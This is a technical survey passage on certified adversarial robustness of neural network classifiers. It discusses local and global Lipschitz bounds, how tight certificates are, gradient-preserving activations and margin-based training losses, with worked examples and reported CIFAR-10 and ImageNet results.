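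Hein and Andriushchenko worked out such a bound for networks with one hidden layer. For each hidden unit, they calculate the range of its input inside the ball, which limits the slope of its activation function there. They compared this bound with global constants that were already specific to each pair of classes, of the form ‖w_i − w_j‖₂ · L_g. On average, the radius from the global constants was between 21% and 69% of the radius from the local bound on MNIST, depending on how they trained the network, and between 13% and 24% on CIFAR-10. The technique works in principle for deeper networks, but the amount of computation grows quickly because it has to follow almost every path through the network separately.

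In *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give a method for deep networks that needs less computation. If the input of a ReLU stays at or below zero throughout the ball of radius ε around x, its output is constant there and can't pass on any change, so they delete the corresponding row of the weight matrix before it and the corresponding column of the one after it. Deleting rows and columns never increases a spectral norm, so the product of the reduced matrices' norms is never larger than the global product. They also cap each ReLU at a learned maximum, so that units can be constant at the top of their range as well.

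Their example is a network with three inputs. Each of the first two layers multiplies the three values by 3, 2 and 1, and the last layer adds up the results. The global product is 3 · 3 · √3 ≈ 15.6. For x = (1, −1, 0), ε = 0.1 and a cap of 1 on every unit, the first unit in the first layer receives about 3 and stays at its cap, the second receives about −2 and stays at zero, and only the third can vary. The same is true in the second layer, so the local constant is 1.

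On CIFAR-10 at ε = 36/255, Huang and colleagues raised an eight-layer network's certified robust accuracy from 51.3% to 54.3% and its accuracy on unaltered images from 65.7% to 70.7%. Most of the gain depended on using the local bound during training. When they applied it only afterwards, to a network trained with the older method, certified robust accuracy rose to just 51.8%.

Local constants take more computation because each input has its own reduced matrices. For one layer of the CIFAR-10 network, power iteration needed 137 steps per input on average, whereas a global norm is computed only once. The global constant already certified 51.0% of the test images. For another 35.2%, no valid certificate at that radius was possible because the network either misclassified the original image or failed under attack. Only the remaining 13.8% needed a local constant. Because the method relies on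 power iteration, a strict certificate would also need a guaranteed upper bound on each norm.

A local constant cannot simply replace K_ij in the bound for two differently labelled inputs, because x′ may lie outside the ball around x. In the example with a single number, t = −1 and t = 0.2 have gaps of 1 and −1, so both margins are 1. Dividing their sum by the local constant of 0 would give an infinite lower bound, but the inputs are only 1.2 apart. Adding the two certified radii is still valid, because certified balls around differently labelled inputs never overlap. The radius is 1 at t = −1 and 0.1 at t = 0.2, so the inputs must be at least 1.1 apart.

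## How tight the bound and the certificate are

The pairwise bound is tight for two inputs if their logit vectors are only as far apart as the margins require. The Lipschitz constant L is tight if a much smaller value would not be valid. A certificate is tight at an input if its radius is close to the true distance from that input to the decision boundary.

Suppose that x and x′ in the running example are 2.5 apart and that L = 1. Their logit vectors can then be at most 2.5 apart. The actual distance is 1.91, and the pairwise bound is 1.70, which is 89% of it. Given these distances, the smallest valid Lipschitz constant could be anywhere from 1.91/2.5 ≈ 0.76 to 1. The distance from x to the decision boundary is at least 0.99, the certified radius of x, and at most 2.5 − 0.71 = 1.79, because the ball of radius 0.71 around x′ belongs to class 2.

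### The best radius that L alone allows

No formula that uses only a network's logits at x and its Lipschitz constant L can certify a larger radius than m/(√2 · L). Zhang and colleagues remark on this after their proof of the certificate, and the same is true of the corresponding formula in every p-norm.

A simple function shows why. Pick any direction in the input space, and let t be the distance moved from x in that direction. Define the logits as

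f = (2.0 − t/√2, 0.6 + t/√2, −0.4),

and let movements perpendicular to the chosen direction have no effect. Moving the input by t moves the logit vector by exactly t, so L = 1. At t = 0.99, the first two scores are both 1.3 and the prediction is about to change. A formula that returned a larger radius for these logits and this L would be wrong for this function. Larger radii need more information about the network, such as class-pair constants or local constants.

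### Equality with two classes

With two classes, a classifier can be tight in all three senses. Let s(x) be the signed distance of x, which is its distance to the decision boundary, with a plus sign on the side of class 1 and a minus sign on the side of class 2. Let the logit vector be

f = (s/√2, −s/√2).

If s changes by δ, each logit moves by |δ|/√2, so the logit vector moves by |δ|. The signed distance s cannot change by more than the input moves, so L = 1 is valid. It is also the smallest valid constant, because s changes by exactly the distance the input moves when the input heads straight towards the boundary. A correctly classified input has margin √2 · |s|, so its certified radius is √2 · |s|/√2 = |s|, the exact distance to the boundary.

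The pairwise bound is exact too. If s is 3 at one input and −2 at another, the margins are 3√2 and 2√2, so the bound is 5. The logit vectors, (2.12, −2.12) and (−1.41, 1.41), are also 5 apart.

The inputs themselves can still be further apart than that. If the boundary is the vertical axis of a plane, the points (3, 0) and (−2, 0) are directly opposite each other and 5 apart. The points (3, 0) and (−2, 12) have the same signed distances from the boundary and the same logit vectors as the first pair, but they are 13 apart.

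*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) proves the single-output version of this result. If a two-class classifier outputs the signed distance s to its own decision boundary, its certificates are exact, and an attacker can reach the boundary in a single step of length |s| along the gradient. The paper also proves that if the boundary is that of the most accurate possible classifier, no classifier with the same error has better certificates. Nobody can write down the signed distance to that boundary for real data, because the most accurate classifier is unknown. Complicated boundaries are not an obstacle in themselves, since Béthune and colleagues trained a small 1-Lipschitz network to approximate the signed distance to a Koch snowflake, a jagged, almost fractal curve.

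### An exact L with a radius that is too small

For more than two classes, Béthune and colleagues put the distance to the boundary in the score of the predicted class and set all other scores to zero. An input of class 1 at distance 3 from the boundary has the logit vector (3, 0, 0). They prove that this function is 1-Lipschitz, and no smaller constant is valid.

The margin of this input is 3, so the general formula gives a radius of 3/√2 ≈ 2.12, which is 29% too small. The pairwise bound can still be exact. If another input has the logit vector (0, 3, 0), the bound is 6/√2 ≈ 4.24, which equals the distance between the two logit vectors.

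The radius is too small because the logit vector follows a bent path. When the two inputs are directly opposite each other across the boundary, they are 6 apart. As the input moves from one to the other, the logit vector goes from (3, 0, 0) to the origin, then turns through a right angle and continues to (0, 3, 0). It travels 6 but ends only 4.24 from where it started. The general formula has to allow for a logit vector that moves in a straight line, which would make the two classes' logits equal sooner.

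A class-pair constant removes this loss. The gap f₁ − f₂ falls from 3 to −3 over the same distance of 6, and K₁₂ = 1 is valid for all inputs. The radius is then 3/1 = 3, the true distance.

### Three classes with unequal radii

Better logits cannot always make the general formula exact for many classes. Even for some sets of three points, no choice of logits makes it exact.

Take three inputs with labels 1, 2 and 3, surrounded by balls with radii r₁, r₂ and r₃ that all touch each other. Any two centres x_i and x_j are r_i + r_j apart. Suppose that a classifier with L = 1 certifies all three radii with the general formula. The margins must then be at least √2 · r₁, √2 · r₂ and √2 · r₃, so by the pairwise bound, the logit vectors of x_i and x_j are at least r_i + r_j apart. The Lipschitz constant does not allow them to be further apart than that. The pairwise bound is therefore an equality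 for every pair, which forces

f(x_i) − f(x_j) = ((r_i + r_j)/√2) · (e_i − e_j).

The differences from x₁ to x₂, from x₂ to x₃ and from x₃ back to x₁ must add up to zero. For the score of class 1, the sum is

((r₁ + r₂) − (r₃ + r₁))/√2 = (r₂ − r₃)/√2,

so r₂ = r₃. The score of class 2 gives r₁ = r₃ in the same way. If the radii are unequal, no such classifier exists. Other values of L do not help, since rescaling the logits changes L and the margins by the same factor.

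The obstacle comes from the formula, because class-pair constants certify all three balls for another classifier. Let the score of class i be r_i − ‖z − x_i‖₂ for inputs z inside ball i, and 0 outside it. At the centre of ball i, class i scores r_i and the other classes score 0. Since the balls do not overlap, the gap between two scores never changes by more than the distance the input moves. Every K_ij can therefore be 1, and the certified radii are exactly r₁, r₂ and r₃.

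With three classes, the general formula never has to lose more than about 13% of each radius. Each centre x_i can have a logit vector in which class i leads two equal scores by m_i and the scores sum to zero, such as (2m₁/3, −m₁/3, −m₁/3) for class 1. The squared distance between two such vectors is (2/3)(m_i² + m_i m_j + m_j²), which is at most (2/3)(m_i + m_j)². If each m_i is √1.5 · r_i, the vectors are at most r_i + r_j apart, so by Kirszbraun's theorem a 1-Lipschitz classifier can take these values at the centres. The formula then certifies √1.5/√2 ≈ 87% of each radius. For radii of 1, 2 and 3, whose centres form a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5, the best choice of logits certifies about 96% of each.

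### What equality requires of a network

The general certificate is exact at x only if the logit vector moves at the full rate L all along the shortest path from x to the boundary. The vector must also move in a straight line, with the leading class's score falling and its competitor's score rising at the same rate. If L is a product of layer constants, every layer must stretch each small step along this path by its full constant. Orthogonal matrices do this in every direction, so in a network of orthogonal layers, how much tightness is lost depends on the activation functions.

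ReLU can greatly reduce the distance that a layer's values move. If two values change from (3, −1) to (3.3, −0.6), they move by 0.5, but after ReLU they change from (3, 0) to (3.3, 0) and move by only 0.3. Sorting the two values with the larger first, instead of applying ReLU, preserves the movement of 0.5 because both pairs are already in order. If the smaller value comes first in both pairs, sorting swaps the entries in each, which also leaves the distance unchanged.

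Computing the absolute value of a single input t shows the effect on a whole network. A first layer of norm 1 can turn t into (t/√2, −t/√2). ReLU then turns one value into |t|/√2 and the other into 0, and a last layer that adds them and divides by √2 returns |t|/2. Sorting the two values instead of applying ReLU gives (|t|/√2, −|t|/√2), and a last layer that subtracts the second from the first and divides by √2 returns |t|.

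Suppose the classifier must decide whether |t| is greater than 1. With suitable constants added, the ReLU network outputs |t|/2 − 1/2 and the sorting network outputs |t| − 1. At t = 3, the nearest boundary point is 2 away. Both networks have a product bound of 1, so the certified radius equals the output, which is 1 for the ReLU network and 2 for the sorting network. The ReLU network's true Lipschitz constant is 1/2, so the whole error here comes from an L twice as large as necessary.

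A ReLU preserves every change in its input only while that input stays positive, where the ReLU is linear. Lipschitz-constrained ReLU networks therefore cannot use their full nonlinear capacity without weakening their gradients, a dilemma that earlier work had identified and Li and colleagues describe. *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* (2022) notes that a 1-Lipschitz layer can shrink the gradient during backpropagation but not enlarge it. In a deep network, this shrinking leaves the layers closest to the input with very small gradients, so they learn slowly.

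### Activations that preserve gradients

A layer preserves gradient norms if it never shortens the gradient passing back through it. If it has as many outputs as inputs, such a layer also never shortens a small step going forward. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (2021) uses the GroupSort activation because it preserves gradient norms. GroupSort divides the values into groups and sorts each group. MaxMin, the sorting step used above, is GroupSort with groups of two. Singla and colleagues introduced Householder activations, a larger family that includes every GroupSort activation.

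The absolute value also works, because its slope is always 1 or −1. It is closely related to sorting a pair of numbers (a, b). Rotating the pair by 45° gives (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2. Taking the absolute value of the first number and rotating back returns the larger and the smaller of a and b. Hu and colleagues use this relation in LipNeXt, which applies the absolute value to an adjustable share of the channels and leaves the others unchanged.

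Preserving lengths severely restricts some layers. Hu and colleagues prove that, if the image wraps around at its edges, a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and perhaps reverse its sign. LipNeXt therefore replaces convolutions with shifts and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

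Sorting all the inputs also gives the largest one directly. The networks that Zhang and colleagues proved cannot achieve large margins on the logical AND can only approximate it, with a maximum error of at least 1/2 − 1/(2d) for d inputs between 0 and 1. With ten inputs, that is 0.45, hardly better than the 0.5 from always answering 1/2. However, MaxMin sorts only pairs, and Zhang and colleagues prove that for some functions a MaxMin network needs a depth at least proportional to d.

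Sorting preserves the length of short steps but not all distances. For example, the pairs (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are 2.83 apart, but sorting turns both into (1, −1). A network can therefore change at the full rate everywhere and still bring distant inputs closer together, which makes some certificates too small.

### Signed distance classifiers

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, in *Robust-by-Design Classification via Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks* (2023), tried to build networks with exact certificates. They define a signed distance classifier as one in which every gap f_i − f_j equals the signed distance to the boundary between classes i and j. The margin of such a classifier is the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction, so it doesn't need to be divided by √2 · L.

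For the gap between any two logits to be a signed distance, its gradient must have length 1 almost everywhere. This holds if all layers before the last preserve gradient norms and any two rows of the last weight matrix are exactly 1 apart. Orthonormal rows divided by √2 meet the second condition.

An output whose gradient has length 1 can still differ from the signed distance to the boundary. Suppose an output h equals t up to t = 1, falls to 0.5 at t = 1.5 and then rises again, always with a slope of 1 or −1. The only boundary is at t = 0. At t = 1.5, the certified radius is 0.5 but the boundary is 1.5 away. Brau and colleagues prove that a smooth function with unit gradient around its boundary equals the signed distance in some region near that boundary, but this region may be small. The only smooth functions with unit gradient on the whole input space are linear ones plus a constant, so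 a useful network of this type must have kinks.

Exact radii do not require unit gradients for every pair of classes. In the multiclass construction of Béthune and colleagues, the gap between two losing scores is constant, but the radii are still exact when computed with class-pair constants. Unit gradients for every pair are also not always possible, because with K classes they need at least K − 1 input dimensions. Images have enough dimensions, but a one-dimensional input with three classes does not. In that case f₁ − f₂ and f₂ − f₃ would each have a slope of 1 or −1, so their sum, f₁ − f₃, would have a slope of 2, 0 or −2 instead of the required 1 or −1.

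A layer can preserve gradient norms only if it has no more outputs than inputs, which is a practical difficulty because ordinary image classifiers add channels as they go deeper. Brau and colleagues add channels by rearranging each 2 × 2 block of pixels, which makes the image smaller without changing the total number of values. On CIFAR-10 with normalised pixel values, their networks were 71.9% to 72.7% accurate, compared with 78.0% to 79.0% for three earlier 1-Lipschitz networks. Without normalisation the gap was smaller, and enlarging the images to 256 × 256 pixels before classification raised the new network's accuracy to 78.5%.

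### Measuring how tight L is

For any pair of inputs, the distance between the outputs divided by the distance between the inputs is a lower bound on the smallest valid Lipschitz constant. The largest such ratio found, divided by the computed L, gives a conservative estimate of how tight L is.

In 2018, Tsuzuku and colleagues divided the certificate's total error into three factors. They compared the computed Lipschitz constant with an estimate of the true global constant, that estimate with local constants, and the radius from the local constant with the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation they could find. They tested a small network with two convolutional layers, trained once in the ordinary way and once with a method that rewards large certified radii.

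| Source of the error | Ordinary training | Margin training |
|---|---|---|
| Computed L larger than the true global constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| Global constant larger than the local one | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Radius from the local constant smaller than the perturbation found | 1.82 | 1.15 |

In the ordinary network, most of the error came from the computed L. The median certified radius was 0.012, about 80 times smaller than the median adversarial perturbation of 0.97. After margin training, the median certified radius was 1.02, slightly larger than the median perturbation that fooled the ordinary network. The median ratio between the perturbation found and the certified radius was then 1.72.

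The individual factors are estimates. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the gradient at 100 randomly perturbed copies of each input. They took the largest value for each input as its local constant, and the largest local constant as the global one. Both constants can be too low, so the first factor can be too high. The adversarial perturbations came from an attack called DeepFool, which may miss smaller ones, so the total error may also be smaller than it appears.

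A more thorough search gives a better lower bound on the tightness. In *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants*, Losch, Stutz and colleagues (2023) started from 4,000 pairs of training images. They adjusted both images in each pair over 1,000 optimisation steps to maximise the ratio of the change in a logit gap to the distance between the images. They then divided the largest ratio by the computed upper bound. The true tightness is at least as high as the result, because the search may have missed a pair with a larger ratio.

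They used this measurement to compare an earlier training loss with their own, which adapts to the network's current Lipschitz constant. The new loss raised tightness from 71% to 80% for a CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers, and from 53% to 64% for a larger network on Tiny-ImageNet. At 80% tightness, replacing the computed constant with the true one would enlarge a certified radius that depends on it by at most 25%. At 53%, the radius could grow by up to 89%.

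Networks designed to limit every layer to a Lipschitz constant of 1 had less room for improvement. On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer network of this type had a tightness of 86% and another design reached 88%, each with both losses. Training itself may make layers tighter. Hu and colleagues point to experiments with three designs that allow non-orthogonal layers, where the layers became almost orthogonal by the end of training.

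### From a tight L to a tight radius

A global Lipschitz constant describes the fastest change anywhere in the input space, which may occur far from a given input. In the earlier one-dimensional example with a slope of −10, the global constant is exact, but the certified radius at t = −1 is only one eleventh of the distance to the boundary. The constant may also be reached only by changes in the scores that do not affect the prediction, such as raising all scores equally. As the folded function above shows, a radius can be too small even if the relevant gap changes at the full rate everywhere.

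Brau and colleagues measured how tight certified radii are in practice. For each CIFAR-10 test image that a network classified correctly, they searched for the nearest boundary point and divided the certified radius by the distance to the point they found. The search allowed any pixel values for networks with normalised inputs, but only valid ones for networks with raw inputs. The table shows the average ratios, excluding images for which the search did not converge.

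| Network | Normalised inputs, no pixel limits | Raw inputs, valid pixels only |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet9 | 26% | 34% |
| LargeConvNet | 44% | 46% |
| LipConvNet5 | 52% | 58% |
| Unitary-gradient networks | 96% | 70–71% |

The first three networks are 1-Lipschitz by design, yet their certificates covered only about a quarter to a little over half of the estimated distance. The unitary-gradient networks came close to exact certificates when there were no pixel limits, so folds in the function apparently did little to loosen the certificates near these images. Their lower ratio in the second column is plausible because a certificate also covers perturbations that would produce invalid images, so the nearest valid image with a different prediction may be further away than the nearest boundary point. The two columns come from separately trained networks, so their difference does not measure the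 effect of the pixel limits alone. The search may miss the nearest boundary point, so the true ratios could be somewhat higher than these figures.

A loose certified radius lowers certified robust accuracy only when a correctly classified image has a certified radius below ε but is farther than ε from the decision boundary. At ε = 36/255, or about 0.14, an image with a certified radius of 0.5 counts as certified whether the boundary is 0.5 or 2 away.

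Perfectly tight certificates could raise certified robust accuracy at most to the model's accuracy on unaltered images. For the best CIFAR-10 model of Hu and colleagues, the largest possible gain is 11 percentage points at ε = 36/255 and 36.9 points at ε = 108/255. On Tiny-ImageNet, their larger model has an accuracy of 45.5% on unaltered images. Its certified robust accuracy is 35.0% at ε = 36/255 and 18.0% at ε = 108/255, so the largest possible gains are 10.5 and 27.5 points.

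These gains are upper limits, because some of the uncertified images have adversarial examples within ε. An attack can identify these images and so lower the limit. After Huang and colleagues excluded them for their CIFAR-10 network, tighter certificates could add at most 13.8 points.

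## Training networks to separate their logits

A tighter certificate cannot help an input whose margin is too small, so training has to supply the margin. To certify an input at a target radius ε, the network needs a radius m/(√2 · L) of at least ε, which means

m ≥ √2 · L · ε.

If two inputs with different labels both satisfy this margin condition, the pairwise bound implies that their logit vectors are at least 2 · L · ε apart. For L = 1 and ε = 36/255, the margin must be at least 0.20 and the logit distance at least 0.28. If ε is 1 instead, these minimums rise to 1.41 and 2.

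Each loss in this section targets the margin of one input at a time rather than directly separating logit vectors, because a large distance does not guarantee a margin.

Plain cross-entropy is poorly suited to these requirements. With two classes and L = 1, an input that just meets the required margin of 0.20 still has a loss of 0.60, not far below the 0.69 it would have if the network gave both classes equal probability. Training therefore keeps enlarging margins that are already sufficient. With L = 100, the required margin is 20, but the loss falls to 0.01 at a margin of 4.6, so training almost stops at less than a quarter of the target radius.

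### Building the target radius into the loss

The most direct remedy is the hinge loss, which Brau and colleagues write as

max(0, √2 · L · ε − m).

The loss is zero when the input is certified at ε, and otherwise equals the required margin minus the input's margin. In the running example with L = 1 and ε = 1, the required margin is 1.41. The input x has a margin of 1.4 and a loss of 0.01, and x′ has a margin of 1.0 and a loss of 0.41.

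Lipschitz-margin training, the method of Tsuzuku and colleagues, keeps cross-entropy but adds √2 · L · ε to the logit of every wrong class before computing the loss. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the logit vector (2.0, 0.6, −0.4) becomes (2.0, 1.31, 0.31), and the loss rises from 0.29 to 0.52. The method recomputes its bound on L at every step in differentiable form, so training can reduce the loss by enlarging the margin or by shrinking L.

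Tsuzuku and colleagues warn that constant functions become optimal if the target radius is extremely large. For two classes, the pairwise bound shows when this happens. Two differently labelled inputs at distance D have margins that add up to at most √2 · L · D. After the method subtracts √2 · L · ε from each, the adjusted margins add up to at most √2 · L · (D − 2ε). If ε is greater than D/2, this sum is negative for every positive L, so the average loss on the two inputs is above ln 2. A constant function has L = 0 and an average loss of exactly ln 2, which is lower than that of any non-constant classifier on these inputs.

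Prach and Lampert introduced a version with a temperature in 2022. It subtracts an offset a from the correct class's score, divides all scores by a temperature t, and multiplies the resulting cross-entropy by t:

loss = t · CrossEntropy(softmax((f(x) − a · e_y)/t), y),

where y is the correct class. Lowering the correct score by a has the same effect on softmax as raising all the others by a, so an offset of √2 · L · ε reproduces the requirement of Lipschitz-margin training. As t approaches 0, the loss approaches the hinge loss max(0, a − m). A larger t also rewards margins beyond the target, which, according to Brau and colleagues, raises certified robust accuracy at large radii but costs more accuracy on unaltered inputs.

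In their later experiments at ε = 36/255, Prach and Lampert usually set both a and t to 1/4. For L = 1, an offset of 1/4 corresponds to a radius of 0.18, or 45/255, so they trained for a somewhat larger radius than they tested.

GloRo (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson) adds an extra class that stands for "not certified". The extra class's score is the runner-up's score plus √2 · L · ε. In the running example with ε = 0.5, this is 0.6 + 0.71 = 1.31, which is below the top class's score of 2.0, so x is certified. With ε = 1, it is 2.01, so x is not certified. Cross-entropy over all K + 1 classes then penalises an uncertified prediction in the same way as a wrong one.

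A successor called EMMA adapts the offset to each input. According to Brau and colleagues, the offset depends on the current runner-up class, so training requires the large radius against the class that is close rather than against all classes equally. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt with this loss. For ImageNet, they set the maximum training radius to 1.5 times the test radius. With ε = 36/255 and L = 1, this gives a margin of 0.30 and a logit distance of 0.42.

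### How sharply the loss enforces the target

With two classes, the loss of Lipschitz-margin training can be written in terms of the certified radius r = m/(√2 · L):

loss = ln(1 + e^(−√2 · L · (r − ε))).

The target ε determines where the loss starts to rise steeply, and L determines how steeply it rises. If L is large, an input that falls short of the target has a high loss, and one that exceeds it has almost none. If L is small, the loss is nearly flat around the target, so an uncertified input has only a slightly higher loss than a certified one.

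But training can change L. When many inputs fall short of the target, shrinking L reduces their loss even if their radii stay the same. Losch and colleagues see this as a weakness of GloRo and similar methods. They argue that minimising L leaves some training inputs too close to the decision boundary and makes the boundary too smooth to fit the data.

Their calibrated loss removes L from the formula by dividing the output by its own Lipschitz constant. For a classifier with a single output, it is

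loss = ln(1 + e^(−(r − ε)/σ)), where σ = ε/ln((1 − p)/p).

The user chooses p, which Losch and colleagues call the slack. A smaller p makes the loss sharper. For ε = 0.5 and p = 0.01, σ is 0.11. Multiplying all outputs by 10 changes neither r nor this loss, so the network cannot lower the loss by scaling its scores. A small penalty keeps the Lipschitz constant from growing without limit. The multi-class formula in their supplement has the same form for each wrong class, but with 2ε instead of ε in the exponent.

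Apart from a constant factor, all of these losses have the form ln(1 + e^(−s · (r − target))) when there are two classes:

| Loss | Target radius | Sharpness s |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 0 | √2 · L |
| Lipschitz-margin training | ε | √2 · L, with L changing during training |
| Offset a and temperature t, with L = 1 | a/√2 | √2/t |
| Calibrated loss, single output | ε | ln((1 − p)/p)/ε |

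### Small or large Lipschitz constants

To gain certified accuracy, many methods fix the Lipschitz constant L at 1 or try to make it small. Losch and colleagues instead allow a large constant and push the logits further apart. They first compared the approaches on two moons, a toy data set of two interlocking crescents in the plane. They placed 2,000 training points with a gap of exactly 0.3 between the classes, so a perfect classifier can certify every point at ε = 0.15.

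They trained seven-layer networks with each loss. When the target equalled the true gap, GloRo produced a very smooth boundary and left some points uncertified, while the calibrated loss with p = 10⁻¹² classified and certified every point. When the target was wider than the true gap, GloRo eventually produced an almost straight boundary, while the calibrated loss lost certified accuracy only slowly. But with a slack of p = 0.25, the calibrated loss did about as badly as GloRo, so its advantage depended on how sharply it enforced the target.

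Losch and colleagues also tried networks made of 1-Lipschitz layers, with three depths and three strengths of margin regularisation. None had a certified robust accuracy above 90%, but a 1-Lipschitz function that certifies all the points must exist, because the classes are 2ε apart. The training loss is a more likely cause of this result than the Lipschitz constant, although these particular networks may be unable to represent such a function. The gap between the networks' two logits could change by at most 2 per unit of distance, so a point certified at exactly 0.15 could still have a cross-entropy loss of 0.55. The calibrated loss had a sharpness of 184, which lets the points with the smallest radii dominate training.

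On CIFAR-10, Losch and colleagues compared their loss with the loss originally used to train each of several networks. In the table, 4C3F has four convolutional and three fully connected layers, 6C2F has six and two, and SLL-XL is an 85-layer network built from 1-Lipschitz layers. The last column gives the largest class-pair constant K_ij.

| Network and loss | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Largest K_ij |
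|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4C3F, GloRo | 77.4% | 59.6% | 24.8% | 7.4 |
| 4C3F, calibrated | 77.6% | 61.4% | 29.1% | 72.1 |
| 6C2F, GloRo | 77.0% | 58.4% | not reported | 15.8 |
| 6C2F, calibrated | 77.6% | 61.3% | 27.7% | 709.3 |
| SLL-XL, original | 73.3% | 65.8% | 51.3% | 1.41 |
| SLL-XL, calibrated | 73.0% | 65.5% | 51.0% | 59.4 |

The calibrated loss improved both of the smaller networks, but the size of the constant does not explain the gain. The two networks trained with this loss have almost the same certified accuracy at 36/255, although one constant is ten times the other. For SLL-XL, the constant rose from 1.41 to 59.4 and the results hardly changed. SLL-XL was originally trained with the loss that has an offset and a temperature, which already fixes the sharpness when L = 1. Losch and colleagues say their loss brought no improvement there because the two losses are similar.

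Two of their other experiments support the same conclusion. Varying the weight of the penalty on the constant from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁴ changed the constant greatly but barely affected certified accuracy. Multiplying GloRo's outputs by a fixed factor also had little or no effect, since training could compensate by changing L.

### What rescaling settles

Béthune and colleagues argue that a small Lipschitz constant L is not in itself a disadvantage. Dividing any network's logits by L makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its decisions or certified radii. Every classifier that Losch and colleagues trained with a large constant therefore has a 1-Lipschitz equivalent.

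Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, to show that such networks can fit difficult boundaries. They attribute the networks' reputation for poor accuracy partly to the usual practice of leaving the temperature at 1. With a suitable loss parameter, a small 1-Lipschitz convolutional network reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10.

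The value of L still matters if one fixes it during training and leaves the loss unchanged. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) reports results for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different values of L. The table gives their averages over three runs. The last column uses the formula for plain cross-entropy with two classes to give the certified radius at which the loss has fallen to 0.01.

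| L during training | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 (0.14) | Radius at a loss of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 3.25 |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 0.81 |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 0.20 |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 0.10 |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 0.03 |

With L = 1, the loss rewards radii more than twenty times the one in the test, which strongly favours enlarging the margins of easy images at the expense of difficult ones. With L = 128, enlarging an image's margin barely reduces the loss even at radii well below 0.14. Certified accuracy is highest at intermediate values of L.

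Chiron and colleagues propose calibrating L so that the network's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Their method adjusts L after each pass through the training data until the two match. Without an offset, L settled at about 35 on CIFAR-10, far above the value with the best certified accuracy in the table. They acknowledge that the calibrated L does not necessarily maximise certified robustness, and use an offset to move towards larger radii. *LipSSD* (2026) uses a temperature in the same way for an object detector, where a setting equivalent to a larger L improves accuracy but reduces robustness.

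Changing the temperature can replace changing L, so the absolute size of L is not a real point of dispute. It is still open whether to force every layer to have Lipschitz constant 1 or to let the layers' constants vary and penalise their product. Rescaling doesn't settle this, because the two approaches lead training to different functions and may give bounds of different tightness.

The evidence on that question is mixed. On Tiny-ImageNet, Losch and colleagues certified 25.3% of images at a radius of 36/255 with an unconstrained network of 4.3 million parameters. They list 24.7% for a constrained network with 39 million parameters and 23.2% for one with 1.1 billion. Hu and colleagues later reached 32.0% with 64 million parameters and orthogonal layers. The networks differ in much more than how they limit L, so these figures do not isolate the effect of that choice.

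### Dividing a limited margin among inputs

For a fixed Lipschitz constant L, the distance between two differently labelled inputs limits the sum of their margins, so raising the margin at one can force a lower margin at the other. A loss function therefore also has to determine which inputs get larger margins.

Singla and colleagues, who introduced last-layer normalisation, also used a term that rewards the margin m directly by subtracting γ · max(m, 0) from cross-entropy, where γ is a constant. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) criticises this term because its gradient jumps at m = 0 and can dominate the gradient of cross-entropy. The term rewards correctly classified inputs by γ per unit of margin, even those already far from the boundary, and gives misclassified inputs no reward.

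Lai and colleagues instead reduce the loss of inputs that already have large margins. Their logit annealing loss is

−T · (1 − p_y)^β · ln p_y,

where p_y is the softmax probability of the correct class after subtracting an offset from its score and dividing all scores by the temperature T. Without the factor (1 − p_y)^β, this would be the loss with offset and temperature. For β = 1, the factor halves the loss at a probability of 0.5 and divides it by 100 at a probability of 0.99.

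The justification for the loss is a theorem about networks of limited capacity, meaning limited ability to fit arbitrary labels. By this theorem, if capacity is low, the margin loss on the training data cannot be far below the error on new data. But the upper bound on capacity is too weak to make the theorem informative for real images. The bound is proportional to the average length of the input vectors, which is about 28 for CIFAR-10 images with pixel values around 0.5. For L = 1 and a margin loss that falls from 1 to 0 over one unit of margin, the bound is 28, although capacity can never exceed 1. The resulting lower limit on the training loss is negative.

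The experiments are better evidence. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with the added margin reward and 0.284 with logit annealing. The radii also varied less with annealing than with the margin reward, as one would expect if annealing spreads the margin more evenly.

On ImageNet, switching an earlier network called LiResNet to the annealing loss raised its certified accuracy from 35.3% to 36.6% at 36/255 and from 16.9% to 18.7% at 108/255. On CIFAR-10, the same change to the larger version of BRONet, Lai and colleagues' own network, raised certified accuracy from 70.2% to 70.6% at 36/255 but lowered it from 43.0% to 42.5% at 108/255.

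### The same architecture with different losses

Prach and Lampert tested how far the loss alone can move a network between accuracy and certified accuracy. They built one 1-Lipschitz architecture for CIFAR-10 and trained it with the loss

CrossEntropy(softmax(f(x)/(std(f(x)) + t) − e_y), y),

where std(f(x)) is the standard deviation of the scores and t is a parameter. Prach and Lampert obtained these results:

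| t | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2% | 0.0% |
| 1/10 | 76.8% | 61.7% |

When t = 0, dividing by the standard deviation removes the overall scale of the scores. Logits that differ by thousandths can then give the same loss as logits that differ by whole units, so the loss does not favour a margin of 0.20. When t = 1/10, very small scores stay small after the division, so the network has to spread its logits to reduce the loss.

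The high accuracy at t = 0 shows that a 1-Lipschitz architecture does not by itself prevent a network from generalising to new images. But no value of t gave good results on both measures. Losch and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they varied the slack, p, of their calibrated loss. As p rose from 0.01 to 0.8, the accuracy of the 4C3F network fell from 80% to 68%, while its certified accuracy at 36/255 peaked at 61.9% for p = 0.4.

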